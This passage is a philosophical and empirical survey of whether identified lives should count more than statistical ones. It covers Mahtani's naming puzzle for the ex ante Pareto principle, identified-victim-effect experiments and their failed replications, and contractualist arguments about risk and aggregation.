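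The logician Gottlob Frege noticed that someone can believe something about an object under one name and not under another. Mahtani (2024), in *Precis of The Objects of Credence*, extends this to degrees of confidence. If Tom doesn't know that George Orwell and Eric Blair are the same man, he can rationally be confident that Orwell is a writer and doubt that Blair is. A person's expected welfare is calculated from degrees of confidence, so it can also vary with the name used for that person.

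*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* (Mahtani, 2020) develops the problem with a doctor, Penelope, who is expecting two patients, Alice and Belinda, with the same acute illness. She has one dose of the cure. A full dose gives a patient a welfare of 10, half a dose gives 4, and no dose gives 0. The receptionist calls to say that a Ms Smith has arrived and that a Ms Jones will come later. Penelope knows these are her two patients but not which is which, and thinks both possibilities equally likely. She can give the whole dose to the first patient to arrive or split it between the two.

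| | Alice is Ms Smith | Alice is Ms Jones |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Alice 10, Belinda 0 | Alice 0, Belinda 10 |
| Split the dose | Alice 4, Belinda 4 | Alice 4, Belinda 4 |

Under first come, first served, Alice has an even chance of 10, and so does Belinda. Ms Smith, however, is certain to get the dose and Ms Jones is certain not to. The expected welfare under each name is:

| | Alice | Belinda | Ms Smith | Ms Jones |
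|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Split the dose | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

First come, first served is better for both Alice and Belinda, but it is better for one of Ms Smith and Ms Jones and worse for the other, even though they are the same two people and Penelope has the same information in both calculations. The ex ante Pareto principle therefore rules out splitting the dose if she thinks of her patients by first name, but does not settle the choice if she thinks of them by surname.

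The conflict remains even when the surnames do not reveal the outcome. Mahtani shows this by making the cure slightly unreliable, so that Ms Smith's expected welfare is a little below 10 and Penelope no longer knows how Ms Smith will end up. Because that figure describes Ms Smith's prospects, the conflict is not just the familiar gap between ex ante and ex post.

### Could some names be the right ones?

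Mahtani thinks the obvious solution, a rule that uses people's real names and ignores contrived descriptions, cannot be defended. Suppose a decision-maker has dropped a coin under the sofa without seeing how it landed. She can define "the F" as Chris if the coin landed heads and Dom if it landed tails, and "the F*" as the other one. Each description picks out exactly one living person, and together they cover both people. If a policy gives 10 to Chris on heads and to Dom on tails, then Chris and Dom each have an expected welfare of 5, while the F has 10 and the F* has 0. Similar descriptions can be constructed for almost any choice that involves at least two people and some uncertainty.

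Insisting on proper names doesn't help, because the decision-maker can name the F "Frank". It also doesn't help to say that she knows Chris but has no idea who the F is. Mahtani imagines someone else in the room who has looked under the sofa, shows the decision-maker photographs of the F, and tells her stories about the F's life. The decision-maker could then know far more about the F than about Chris. If the principle always used the names she knew most about, learning a trivial fact about a person could reverse the result.

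A more technical candidate, from philosophy of language, is the rigid designator, which picks out the same individual in every possible world. "George Orwell" is rigid, but "the person who wrote *Animal Farm*" is not, since someone else might have written the book. "Eric Blair" is also rigid and names the same man, so there is no possible world in which Orwell is not Blair. Yet a decision-maker who is unsure whether they are the same man needs to consider a state in which they are different people. The states in her calculation are therefore ways things might be for all she knows, and an ordinary name need not pick out the same person in all of them.

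One could still choose the names that identify people by their most relevant features. Mahtani objects that deciding which features are relevant is a moral choice. The ex ante Pareto principle was appealing because it depended only on each person's prospects and seemed to require no such choice.

### Under some names or under all

That leaves two ways to complete the principle, and Mahtani names both after theories of vagueness. On the subvaluationist reading, an option is better for everyone if it is better for everyone under at least one acceptable set of names. An acceptable set has exactly one name for each person, and the decision-maker knows this.

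This reading turns the principle into utilitarianism. Suppose a policy gives six people an expected welfare of 6, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and someone has rolled a die out of the decision-maker's sight. She can use the unseen result to define six new names, each equally likely to refer to any of the six people. Under these names, everyone has an expected welfare of 2, a sixth of the total. She can do the same for any other policy, so the policy with the larger total is better for everyone under these names. Harsanyi reached a similar result by imagining an observer who is equally likely to be any member of society. Critics asked why morality should follow the preferences of someone so ignorant. Mahtani's derivation doesn't need this observer, only names that the decision-maker cannot match to people. Mahtani still rejects the reading, because a principle about each person considered separately should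 not depend only on the total.

She prefers the supervaluationist reading, on which an option is better for everyone only if it is better for everyone under every acceptable set of names. On this reading, no option in Penelope's case is better for everyone, because first come, first served is worse for Ms Jones.

The repaired principle is less demanding, so some well-known objections to egalitarianism lose their force. In one of Mahtani's examples, Neil has 15 whatever happens, while Martha can have either 4 for certain or an even chance of 9 or 0. The gamble is better for Martha in expectation and doesn't affect Neil, so rejecting it seems perverse. But suppose "the H" refers to Martha in the good state and Neil in the bad one, and "the H*" refers to the other person in each state.

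| | Martha | Neil | The H | The H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 4.5 | 15 | 12 | 7.5 |
| Certain option | 4 | 15 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The gamble is worse for the H*, so the repaired principle doesn't apply. It doesn't apply to Adam and Bill either, because the child who would do worse on the risky medicine gets 0.65 from it and 0.8 from the safe one. This result is close to what Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve wanted, but the reasoning is different. Their informed guardians know which child will lose, whereas Teresa can use a description such as "the child who would do worse" to consider that child's interests before she knows who it is.

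The principle still has force when people share the same fate, because changing their names then changes nothing. Suppose Harry and Ian will both have 9 or both have 0, with equal probability, or can both have 4 for certain. The gamble has an expected value of 4.5 for each of them however they are named, so the principle favours it. But an ex post prioritarian who adds up the square roots of their outcomes prefers the certain option, which scores 4 against the gamble's expected 3. The repair therefore protects egalitarians more than prioritarians. It also leaves the principle strongest in the cases of shared risk where Fleurbaey had already decided to keep it.

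### Does the repair go too far?

Bovens (2024), in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, accepts that something has to change. Suppose one option gives Alice 1 and Belinda 0 for certain, and another gives each of them slightly less than 0.5. The ex ante Pareto principle does not rank these options. The decision-maker then learns that the two women are also called Ms Smith and Ms Jones, but not which is which. Identified by surname, each woman has an expected welfare of 0.5 under the unequal option, so the principle now favours it as better for everyone. Bovens calls this "Ex-Ante Pareto on steroids" and agrees that uncertainty about names cannot make such a moral difference.

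Bovens objects that the repair also removes support for fair lotteries. Suppose a full dose is worth 1 and half a dose is worth only a tiny amount. Tossing a coin for the full dose gives Alice and Belinda an expected welfare of 0.5 each, and both would prefer that to splitting it. The ex ante Pareto principle seems to explain why the toss is right. But we can call whoever will get the dose "Ms Lucky" and the other patient "Ms Unlucky". Ms Unlucky gets nothing from the toss and would have had a tiny benefit from the split, so on the repaired principle the toss is not better for everyone. Bovens thinks that adding these names should not deprive the lottery of the principle's support.

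In *Replies to commentators*, Mahtani (2024) agrees that the repaired principle does not apply in cases where people expect it to. She answers that we cannot go back to the old principle, because it is incoherent.

The repaired principle permits the lottery, and there are other reasons to hold one. The toss has a much higher expected total than the split, and even an ex post egalitarian would accept the inequality if the alternative left both people with almost nothing. But these reasons apply equally to giving Alice the whole dose without a toss. They explain why the doctor should not split the dose, but not why she should toss a coin, which is Diamond's question.

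The ex ante egalitarian's answer to that question has the same problem, because it depends on how people are named. If there is a toss, Ann and Ben each have an expected welfare of 2. But if we describe them as "the person who will get the good" and "the person who won't", their expected welfare is 4 and 0, with or without a toss. Under these descriptions, the toss makes their prospects no more equal than giving the good directly to one of them. Mahtani notes that the problem extends to Diamond's and Broome's principles of fairness, and to theories that weigh people's competing claims ex ante, such as ex ante contractualism. Someone who values the toss can instead argue that it prevents favouritism, which depends on how the owner chooses and not on anyone's expected welfare.

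In *Ex Ante Pareto and the Opaque-Identity Puzzle* (January 2025), Gustafsson and Kacper Kowalczyk claim to save the original principle. They argue that their solution is better than Mahtani's and is supported by its similarity to a standard solution to an analogous puzzle in quantified epistemic logic, the logic of what people know about individuals. For example, whether a particular lottery ticket might be the winner, for all someone knows, can depend on whether they identify the tickets by number or by colour. Logicians kept talking about what people know about particular things despite such puzzles, which is some reason to hope that welfare economists can keep talking about a person's prospects. However, a solution that favours one way of identifying people would still have to answer Mahtani's objection that choosing between ways is a moral choice.

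Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also argue that the puzzle would have only a limited impact on ethics and welfare economics even if it remained unsolved. That is plausible for choices that affect one person, for risks that everyone shares, and for ex post views, which rank final distributions and then average over them without regard to anyone's prospects. It is less plausible for the claim that a coin toss is fair because it equalises people's prospects, since that claim requires settling whose prospects to compare.

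## Do people favour identified victims over statistical ones?

In Mahtani's example, a doctor's calculation depended on which name she used for a patient. Psychologists have studied the simpler possibility that people help more when they know whose life is at stake, or when the victim has already been determined, even if they don't know who it is.

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished identified lives from statistical ones in 1968. If a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, he wrote, people will flood the post office with small change to save her. But if Massachusetts hospitals will deteriorate without a sales tax, and slightly more patients will die as a result, hardly anyone will donate. The girl's life is identified, while the lives of the extra patients who would die are statistical. Jenni and Loewenstein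 (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, cite this passage alongside the case of Jessica McClure, an eighteen-month-old who spent 58 hours trapped in a well in 1987. Her family received over $700,000 in donations in the months after her rescue, so the money cannot have saved her life.

### What "identified" can mean

Schelling's two cases differ in at least six ways:

- The girl is a settled victim. One particular person will die without help, whereas nothing has yet determined which patients will.
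- Donors know who she is.
- They have vivid details about her, such as her age and the colour of her hair.
- She is one person, and the patients are many.
- Her death is certain without the operation, while the hospital deaths are only expected.
- She is the whole of the group at risk, while the patients who would die are a tiny share of everyone who uses the hospitals.

Jenni and Loewenstein tested the effects of vividness, certainty, the share of the group at risk, and whether the dangerous event has already happened. These features tend to occur together, since anyone who is certain to die is also 100% of a group of one, so they wrote pairs of scenarios meant to vary one feature at a time. To test the share, they described a traffic programme that would save exactly 25 lives a year, either 25 of the 50,000 people who die on American roads or all 25 who die at one interchange. In the first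 study, 86 people rated how important it was to deal with each risk.

| Feature of the victims | Rated more important with the feature | Rated less important | Rated equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid description | 9% | 15% | 75% |
| Certain to die without help | 30% | 7% | 63% |
| Large share of the group at risk | 51% | 15% | 34% |
| Dangerous event already happened | 14% | 28% | 58% |

Another 41 people saw each pair side by side. The preference for preventing certain deaths was no longer significant, but half of these people still put the interchange first, and only 7% put the national programme first. A second study, of 121 airport visitors, had similar results. Visitors gave higher priority to preventing two pedestrian deaths when they read that these were 2 of the 4 deaths at a junction than when they read that they were 2 of 1,700 in Pennsylvania, although the difference narrowly missed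 statistical significance. A detailed description of the victim again made no reliable difference, even with a photograph.

Jenni and Loewenstein suggested that the whole effect might come from the share of the group that is saved. They acknowledged that people might instead prefer a programme that ends all the deaths at one interchange because it sounds more effective than one that prevents 25 deaths out of 50,000. They also pointed out that the choice of group is largely a matter of framing, since every death at the interchange is also a death on American roads.

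### A settled victim without a name

In the fourth pair of scenarios, one particular person was in danger in both versions, so the pair did not test whether it matters that the victim has already been determined. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, designed an experiment to isolate this factor. They gave each student $10 in tokens, then had the students draw cards to decide which half kept the money and which half lost it. Each student who kept the money could give some of it to one who had lost it. In one condition, givers drew the recipient's number just before deciding how much to give, and in the other they drew it just afterwards. They never learned who the recipient was.

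Students gave $3.42 on average if they had already drawn the number and $2.12 if they had not. Almost the same share of each group gave something, but 46% of those who had already drawn the number gave at least half their money, compared with 19% of those who had not.

Small and Loewenstein then approached 234 people in public places around Pittsburgh, paid them $5 for an unrelated survey, and asked them to donate some of it towards a house for a needy family. Each person read a letter describing four families. Some read that Habitat for Humanity, a housing charity, had already chosen one of the families, and others read that it would choose one. Neither version identified the family. People gave an average of $2.93 when the family had already been chosen and $2.33 when it had not.

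Sympathy for someone's particular traits cannot explain these differences, because donors had the same information about the recipients in both conditions. In a follow-up survey, 42 students each read one of the two versions of the letter, and both groups gave similar ratings of how needy the family was and how likely the money was to reach it. The statistics are less convincing, because the result for donations to the housing charity was only just significant. In the first experiment, the researchers also assigned students to conditions in groups of ten, so there were fewer independent observations than the 76 students suggest. Small and Loewenstein also found a similar pattern for punishment in *The Devil You Know*, where people punished identified wrongdoers more than equivalent unidentified ones.

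### One girl or millions of people

*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) used a contrast closer to Schelling's. Participants could again donate from $5 they had just earned, this time to Save the Children. Some saw a photograph and short description of one little girl, while others read statistics about hunger affecting millions of people in Africa. Half of the 121 participants first read a brief lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics.

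| | Girl | Statistics |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| After the lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |

The lesson nearly closed the gap, but only by making people give the girl less. In another of their studies, people gave $2.38 when they read about the girl alone and $1.43 when the letter added the statistics. In a further study, people who had just done arithmetic problems gave the girl less than people who had just answered questions about their feelings. Donations in response to the statistics did not differ significantly between the two groups.

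Small and colleagues concluded that donations to the girl depended on sympathy and that deliberate thought weakens sympathy. However, participants' ratings of their own feelings in the first study did not differ significantly between conditions. The design also cannot show which feature of the girl affected donations, because she differed from the statistics in nearly every way on the list above.

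### One child or eight

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, separated the number of victims from what donors know about them. They asked 247 students at the Hebrew University how much they would give towards a drug costing 1.5 million shekels, which would save either one sick child or eight. The cost was the same in both cases, and the drug would save either all the children or none, so the share of the group saved was also the same. These were the average amounts students said they would give, in shekels:

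| What students knew | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| No personal details | 47 | 44 |
| Age | 26 | 47 |
| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and photograph | 84 | 43 |

Identifying the victims significantly changed how much students offered only when there was a single child and a photograph was included. Students offered about twice as much to save one photographed child as to save all eight, even though the single child was always one of the same eight. But the averages are noisy, because each comes from only about 30 students, whose answers varied widely. Stating a single child's age appeared to cut donations almost in half, yet even that difference was not significant.

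### Larger samples

The effect has looked much weaker as evidence has accumulated. In 2016, Lee and Feeley pooled 41 effects from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying victims and helping them. That is a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation, or about 20 cents out of $5 if donations varied as much as they did in Small and colleagues' first study. The average correlation was 0.10 for single identified victims and slightly negative for identified groups. Gilad Feldman, a psychologist who has co-written several replications in this area, summarised the later evidence in a signed peer review.

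Even this average may be too high, because researchers are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) reanalysed the same data with a robust Bayesian method, which averages over models with and without publication bias. They found moderate evidence of such bias, and their estimate of the correlation fell to 0.002, which corresponds to less than one cent out of $5. The data were about 15 times as probable if there was no effect as if there was one. The three studies with the most statistical power all found effects close to zero, including one with 12,802 participants.

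Maier, Wong and Feldman also tried to replicate the experiment with the girl and the statistics. FORRT's replication atlas lists the attempt as a failure in its entry on *Sympathy and callousness*. Identification explained essentially none of the variation in donations, and the upper bound of the confidence interval was only 0.3%.

Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated Kogut and Ritov's second study, which compared one child with eight. They recruited 2,003 Americans online and kept 1,835 after exclusions. Participants imagined that they had earned $5 and said how much they would give to one sick child or to eight, with or without names and photographs. They offered about $3 regardless of the number of children or whether they had these details. However, they offered slightly less to children described as Russian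 than to children described as American or to children about whom they knew nothing. Identifying someone can therefore reduce help if it reveals that the person is an outsider.

### Do the changes explain the failures?

Both replications used hypothetical donations. Maier, Wong and Feldman considered this an important change, since Small and colleagues had collected real money. People may readily promise imaginary money to anyone, which would hide a difference that appears when they have to give their own. In Lee and Feeley's analysis, the average correlation in studies with real donations was 0.08 before any correction for publication bias. But another result on Feldman's list suggests the opposite. In a 2022 study by Moche and colleagues, Swedish participants' stated willingness to give differed between one victim and several, but their actual donations did not.

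The study that Majumder and colleagues repeated was also hypothetical, so they did not introduce this problem. But they replaced Israeli students with American online workers, blurred the photographs slightly and limited donations to $5, whereas the original students could name any amount. Many participants chose the maximum, so the limit may have hidden some differences, although the average was $3, which left room for differences to appear.

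People in the online samples can respond to how an appeal is written. Chan and Feldman (2025), in *Factors impacting effective altruism*, recruited 1,403 people from the same platform and reproduced several other patterns in charitable giving, including a preference for helping one's own group (about half a standard deviation).

An average effect near zero could hide effects in opposite directions. *Cognitive abstraction increases prosociality when loyalty is valued lowly, but decreases prosociality when loyalty is valued highly* (2025) reports such a pattern. The researchers described a charitable cause either abstractly or concretely, and which description worked better depended on how much the donor valued loyalty. This could explain some of the mixed results, but it would also mean that people have no general preference for identified victims.

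Feldman declares a possible conflict of interest, and his list was meant to draw attention to mixed and failed results, so his summary is not neutral. Still, the results from large samples are consistent enough that I don't expect a name and a photograph to raise donations much in general. A large replication with real money would be the best test of whether I am too pessimistic.

### Which component has support?

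Most of this later evidence concerns names, photographs and personal stories. Lee and Feeley's analysis left out Small and Loewenstein's experiments on settled victims and Jenni and Loewenstein's scenarios, so we learn little about those two components from correcting it for publication bias.

Of the proposed explanations, the share of the group at risk has the most consistent support. It mattered both when people rated scenarios separately and when they compared them directly, and Small and Loewenstein cite two other papers from 1997 with similar results. This evidence comes mostly from judgements about hypothetical programmes, so it does not show that the share affects what people pay. Two experiments of modest size, using real donations, give some support to the idea that people give more when the victim has already been determined. The evidence for certainty is mixed, and vivid descriptions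 did not strengthen the preference for identified victims even in Jenni and Loewenstein's original tests.

The claim that people favour one victim over many has also weakened. Feldman lists one study in which three adults received more help than one, and another in which people donated more when more children were affected. Majumder and colleagues found that participants offered similar amounts for one child and for eight. It is strange to value eight lives about the same as one, but this result does not show a preference for the single victim.

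If people respond to the share of a group that dies, their concern is distribution-level in the strong sense. The same 25 deaths matter more to them when the risk is concentrated, and they could not learn the group's size from any one victim's situation. If they respond to whether the victim is already determined, their concern is for a particular person, even one they could not name.

### Rescue and prevention

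Schelling's example was about a tax, and governments might favour rescue over prevention even if donors do not. Jenni and Loewenstein describe this as a widespread belief, but they support it largely with striking cases. In one, surgeons tried to separate conjoined twins whose chance of surviving the operation was below 1%, and some news media contrasted the cost with modest funding for basic and preventive care. Showing that governments generally favour rescue would require comparing the cost per death prevented across many rescue and prevention programmes, because a government could fund a few expensive rescues and still spend generously on prevention.

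There is better evidence that professionals decide differently about individuals and groups. Kogut and Ritov cite a 1990 study in which Redelmeier and Tversky found that physicians were more likely to order an additional test when considering an individual patient than when considering a group. A health service that sets rules for groups may therefore choose differently from the doctors who apply them to individual patients.

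Blame may push officials in the same direction. Jenni and Loewenstein asked people to imagine running a hospital on a tight budget. In one version, they refused to pay for an expensive treatment that had a 0.1% chance of saving a child with lead poisoning. In the other, they refused to pay for a screening programme when there was a 0.1% chance that any child in the community would be exposed to fatal levels of lead. A child died in both versions, and people felt more responsible when they had refused the treatment. An official who expected to feel this way would have a reason to fund the treatment first, whether or not that is the right choice.

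## Should identified lives count for more?

The case for giving identified and statistical lives equal weight is that every statistical death is the death of someone, and that person loses just as much even if nobody could name them in advance. The bioethicists Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler made this argument about HIV budgets, where prevention may save more people than treating people already ill. Żuradzki (2018), in *The normative significance of identifiability*, quotes their view that "statistical lives saved are just as real as identified lives saved".

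Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, calls the underlying principle Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss. It holds that two options with the same expected loss deserve the same treatment, however the possible losses are spread over outcomes. A lottery certain to kill one of a million people and a one-in-a-million chance that all of them die both have an expected loss of one life, so under this principle they deserve the same treatment. Utilitarians readily accept the principle, and much of the resistance to it comes from contractualists.

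### Justifying an act to each person

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is right only if it can be justified to each person under a principle that permits it and that no individual has good enough grounds to reject. People can object only on their own behalf, and their objections can't be added together. In Scanlon's example, a worker in a television transmitter room is suffering extremely painful electric shocks, and freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. No viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as his, so the broadcast has to stop, however many millions are watching.

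Risk makes it less clear what a person's complaint is. Under ex post contractualism, if someone will die, there is a full-strength complaint against death. Ex ante contractualism discounts each complaint by the probability of harm, so a complaint against a 0.1% risk of death is a thousandth as strong as one against certain death. Frick defends the ex ante version in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). Scanlon first favoured the ex post version but changed his mind, crediting an earlier draft of Frick's article.

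In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) sets out Frick's main example. A virus will kill a million children unless they all receive one of three vaccines. On a scale from 0 (death) to 10 (full health), Rüger puts life with one paralysed leg at 8.

| | What happens | Expected deaths | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | 0 | 8 for every child |
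| Vaccine 2 | Each child has a 0.1% chance of dying and is otherwise healthy | 1,000 | 9.99 for every child |
| Vaccine 3 | 1,000 known children die and the rest are healthy | 1,000 | 0 for 1,000 children, 10 for the rest |

If Ann were the only child, anyone who cared about her would choose Vaccine 2 over Vaccine 1. The same reasoning applies to every other child, so Frick chooses Vaccine 2 for all of them. Whatever happens, the government can tell each child that it acted in that child's interest. An ex post contractualist has to choose Vaccine 1, because with Vaccine 2 some child will almost certainly die, and that child's complaint is stronger than any complaint about a paralysed leg.

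Both versions choose Vaccine 1 over Vaccine 3. Switching to Vaccine 3 would take 8 points from each of the 1,000 doomed children and give each of the others only 2. Frick therefore ranks Vaccine 2 first and Vaccine 3 last, although those two vaccines have the same expected number of deaths. He thinks it matters whether we know only that someone will die or know that a particular person will.

The view can also favour one known person over a larger number of statistical lives. Suppose a trapped miner will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could make the mine safer for 100 future workers, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% and saving two lives in expectation. Frick would still rescue the miner, because each worker's claim to a reduction of 2 percentage points is far weaker than the miner's claim to be rescued, and the workers' claims can't be added together.

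With 1,000 future workers, the expected number of deaths resulting from the rescue rises to 20. Frick agrees that ex ante contractualism then goes too far, and he lets people's overall wellbeing outweigh the strongest claim. Rüger objects that anyone can make this move. An ex post contractualist could say that a million paralysed legs are too much harm to accept in order to avoid 1,000 deaths, and so choose Vaccine 2 after all.

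### Policies carried out in stages

Judging policies only by people's prospects might let a lottery justify almost anything that follows it. Suppose researchers draw lots, perform harmful experiments on the people selected, and use the results to cure everyone else. Before the draw, the programme could be in everybody's interest. Frick's decomposition test is meant to rule it out. The test splits a policy into separate actions and requires each to be justifiable to each person when it is performed. The draw may pass, but the experiment fails because by then the researchers are inflicting severe hardship on people they have already picked out. Vaccine 2 passes because each injection is still a good bet for the child who gets it.

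Steuwer applies the decomposition test to a wartime story told by Anatol Rapoport, who could not vouch for it. Pilots at an Allied air base had a 25% chance of surviving their missions. Under an alternative plan, half of them, chosen by lot, would fly with extra bombs and too little fuel to return, and the other half would not fly. Every pilot's chance of survival would have doubled to 50%, but the base rejected the plan. The test explains why, since sending out a pilot who has already lost the draw dooms him. The test can therefore forbid a policy that improves everyone's prospects, and that improvement was the main argument for Vaccine 2.

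Steuwer then changes the story so that all the pilots take off and nobody, including the commanders, knows which planes carry the bombs. As far as anyone can tell, each pilot still has a 50% chance of surviving when he receives the order, so Frick's view may permit the plan. Steuwer finds it just as objectionable as the original, and it is hard to see how the commanders' ignorance could make it better.

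The last stage may also involve no human decision. In *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, Francis and Karhu (2023) imagine three unconscious patients with a disease that will soon take one of three forms. Each form would spare a different patient and kill the other two. A drug would reverse this, killing the patient who would have lived and saving the others. Once a doctor knows which form the disease has taken, giving the drug means killing one healthy patient to save two, and most people reject that. But programming a robot in advance to give the drug cuts each patient's risk of death from two thirds to one third. Francis and Karhu conclude that it can be permissible to program a machine to do something a person would be wrong to do. They deny that such machines are moral agents. If they are right, it is unclear whether the robot's later step counts as an action that the decomposition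 test should examine.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's Principle of Full Information, however, counts against choosing the drug, because the programmer already knows that this choice would seem wrong whichever form the disease took. Francis and Karhu reply that the principle forbids too much for anyone who would save one life rather than cure any number of headaches. It would forbid delivering aspirin, since deliveries are bound to cause a few fatal accidents, yet few people think the deliveries should stop.

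### Twenty-six glass boxes

Rüger argues that ex ante contractualism brings back the aggregation that contractualists reject. In Rüger's example, a villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 made of extra-heavy glass and one of ordinary glass. You must let him shoot either at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, where flying glass will permanently disfigure each hostage and lower their welfare from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, every contractualist will save her, because nobody else has nearly as much to lose.

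Suppose the boxes are opaque and any hostage could be in the last one. Each hostage's expected welfare is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the last box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Ex ante contractualism therefore lets the person in the last box die. With fewer than 20 people behind the heavy glass, the same calculation would favor saving that person. Whether someone lives thus depends on the number of minor injuries, even though adding another box makes nobody's injury worse.

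Frick accurately describes this calculation as counting the numbers without aggregating, because the numbers matter only through their effect on each person's own prospects. But each hostage is in the position of Harsanyi's observer, who is equally likely to be anyone, so the best option for each is the one with the highest total. Rüger's objection therefore succeeds against anyone who became a contractualist to avoid such results. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, similarly finds that many contractualist principles in the wider literature seem to be aggregation under another name, and that the rest would forbid all action if applied to ordinary risky conduct.

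### The price of a genetic test

An intermediate case between Vaccines 2 and 3 is a vaccine that will fail for every child with a certain gene, when nobody yet knows which children have it. According to Żuradzki, Frick's view makes the right choice depend on the cost of identifying them. If a genetic test is simple and cheap, the government should treat the carriers as known victims and choose Vaccine 1. If the test is very expensive, the government may use the risky vaccine. A cheaper test could make it wrong to use the risky vaccine, even though the vaccine's effect on each child would be unchanged.

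Żuradzki also asks what counts as identifying someone. Small and Loewenstein's participants gave more to a recipient whose number they had already drawn, but a number, a surname or a genotype seems a poor reason to save one stranger over another. Steuwer agrees that names are morally irrelevant. Under contractualism, an act must be justifiable to a person, even if nobody can find that person and give them the justification, so the description "the child with the gene" already includes everything that matters.

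Frick can reply that governments must act on what they know and can't spend unlimited sums on tests. This explains why an official who skips an expensive test may be free of blame, but not why the carriers' claims to be saved are weaker before the test is done.

### Does spreading a risk weaken the case against it?

Michael Otsuka, who joined Voorhoeve in arguing against prioritarianism, thinks that spreading a risk makes no such difference. In one of his cases, as Steuwer retells it, a government must release a hazard over either Florida or California to stop a deadly pathogen. If it chooses Florida, a man named Bob Johnson will lose his leg. If it chooses California, exactly one of forty million people will die, because of a genetic predisposition that nobody can trace. Each Californian's risk is one in forty million, about as trivial as the risks of crossing a road. Yet it seems clear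 that the government should choose Florida, even though Bob will lose his leg.

Otsuka reasons that the tiny risks here add up to the death of one real person. The disappointment of millions of football viewers is different, since no one person suffers all of it. He reaches the same verdict if a giant roulette wheel will pick the Californian at random, because somebody will still die.

Steuwer accepts the first verdict and rejects the second. The Californian with the predisposition is doomed from the start and can object to certain death, even if nobody knows who that person is. Before the wheel spins, no particular person faces certain death. Whoever dies will have had an excellent chance of surviving, which makes them luckless instead of doomed. Steuwer therefore permits the government to spin the wheel and spare Bob's leg, which is a serious drawback of the distinction.

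He also shows that Otsuka's side has trouble treating equal expected losses equally. Suppose a gas has a one-in-forty-million chance of killing all forty million Californians. The expected loss is again one life, but it is very unlikely that anyone will die, so even the unluckiest Californian has only a tiny complaint. To give this case the same weight as the case of the wheel, an ex post contractualist would have to add up forty million tiny complaints. That makes it hard to explain why the football viewers' complaints can't be added up too.

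Population size causes another difficulty. Suppose a chemical would save every Californian from losing a little finger, but carries an independent one-in-forty-million risk of killing each person. The chance that it kills anyone is about 63% for the whole state and 1% for Santa Barbara County, which has 450,000 residents. An ex post view that discounts the objection to a death by the chance that anyone dies could let every small county use the chemical but forbid the state from using it, although each resident would face the same risk and receive the same benefit in both cases.

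### When no fact settles who was saved

When prevention stops a random process from killing people, there may be no fact, even afterwards, about whom it saved. If a country vaccinates its population against a disease that would have killed people at random, some people are alive because of the vaccine, but the process that would have picked them out never ran. Caspar Hare calls such people "merely statistical". Żuradzki distinguishes them from victims who are unknown only because nobody can identify them.

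The problem is identifying whom the vaccine helped and how. Żuradzki illustrates Hare's answer with a small case. Alice and one of four other women will die unless you act, and you can save either Alice or the other woman. If there is a fact about which of the four would have died, either option does something very good for one person. If there is no such fact, saving the other woman only raises each of the four women's chance of survival from 75% to 100%. Hare thinks that, other things being equal, it is better to do something very good for one person than something quite good for each of four, so he favours saving Alice. He also thinks it is better to spread harms than to concentrate them.

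This preference is weak. Hare says that our obligation to help two statistical people is stronger than our obligation to help one identified person, so his argument decides only close cases. Żuradzki also objects that whether the argument applies to a vaccine depends on something that looks arbitrary, namely whether the vaccine fails at random or because of a gene. Steuwer welcomes this result, since the vaccine never had a chance of protecting a child with the gene. That may affect how much a child's parents can complain afterwards, but the child's loss is the same in both cases.

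### Is anyone in the box?

Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, asks instead whether there is anyone to whom we owe a justification. Suppose you must either fire a six-chamber revolver holding one bullet at the person in front of you, or destroy an opaque box that has a one-in-six chance of containing someone. The expected loss is the same. But "the person facing the gun" is a definite standpoint, because we know an actual person occupies it, whereas "the person in the box" is an indefinite one, because it may be empty.

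If the box is full, either choice is justifiable, because the complaints on both sides are equally strong. If it is empty, firing the gun puts a real person at risk for nobody's benefit. Destroying the box is therefore never harder to justify than firing, and is sometimes easier, so Zameska concludes that contractualists must destroy it. On this view, identifying a victim matters only as evidence that the victim exists, and the view gives no weight to names or numbers.

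The view seems to imply that you should destroy the box even if it has a one-in-six chance of containing a hundred people. Zameska replies that this implication comes from contractualism's general ban on aggregation, and concedes that it may count against contractualism.

It is also unclear how many statistical lives the argument covers. Zameska treats them as indefinite standpoints, because nobody knows whether anyone will turn out to be a victim. But "the person the bullet kills" is indefinite in the same way. If the relevant standpoint is that of a person exposed to a risk, all one million children in the vaccine case have definite standpoints. The argument is more convincing when it is uncertain whether the people will exist at all, as with future generations.

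### Small risks of death

Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, argues that the ex ante and ex post views are both mistaken. He starts from partial aggregation, the view that enough lost limbs can outweigh a death but no number of headaches can. On this view, a claim counts only if it is "relevant", meaning strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.

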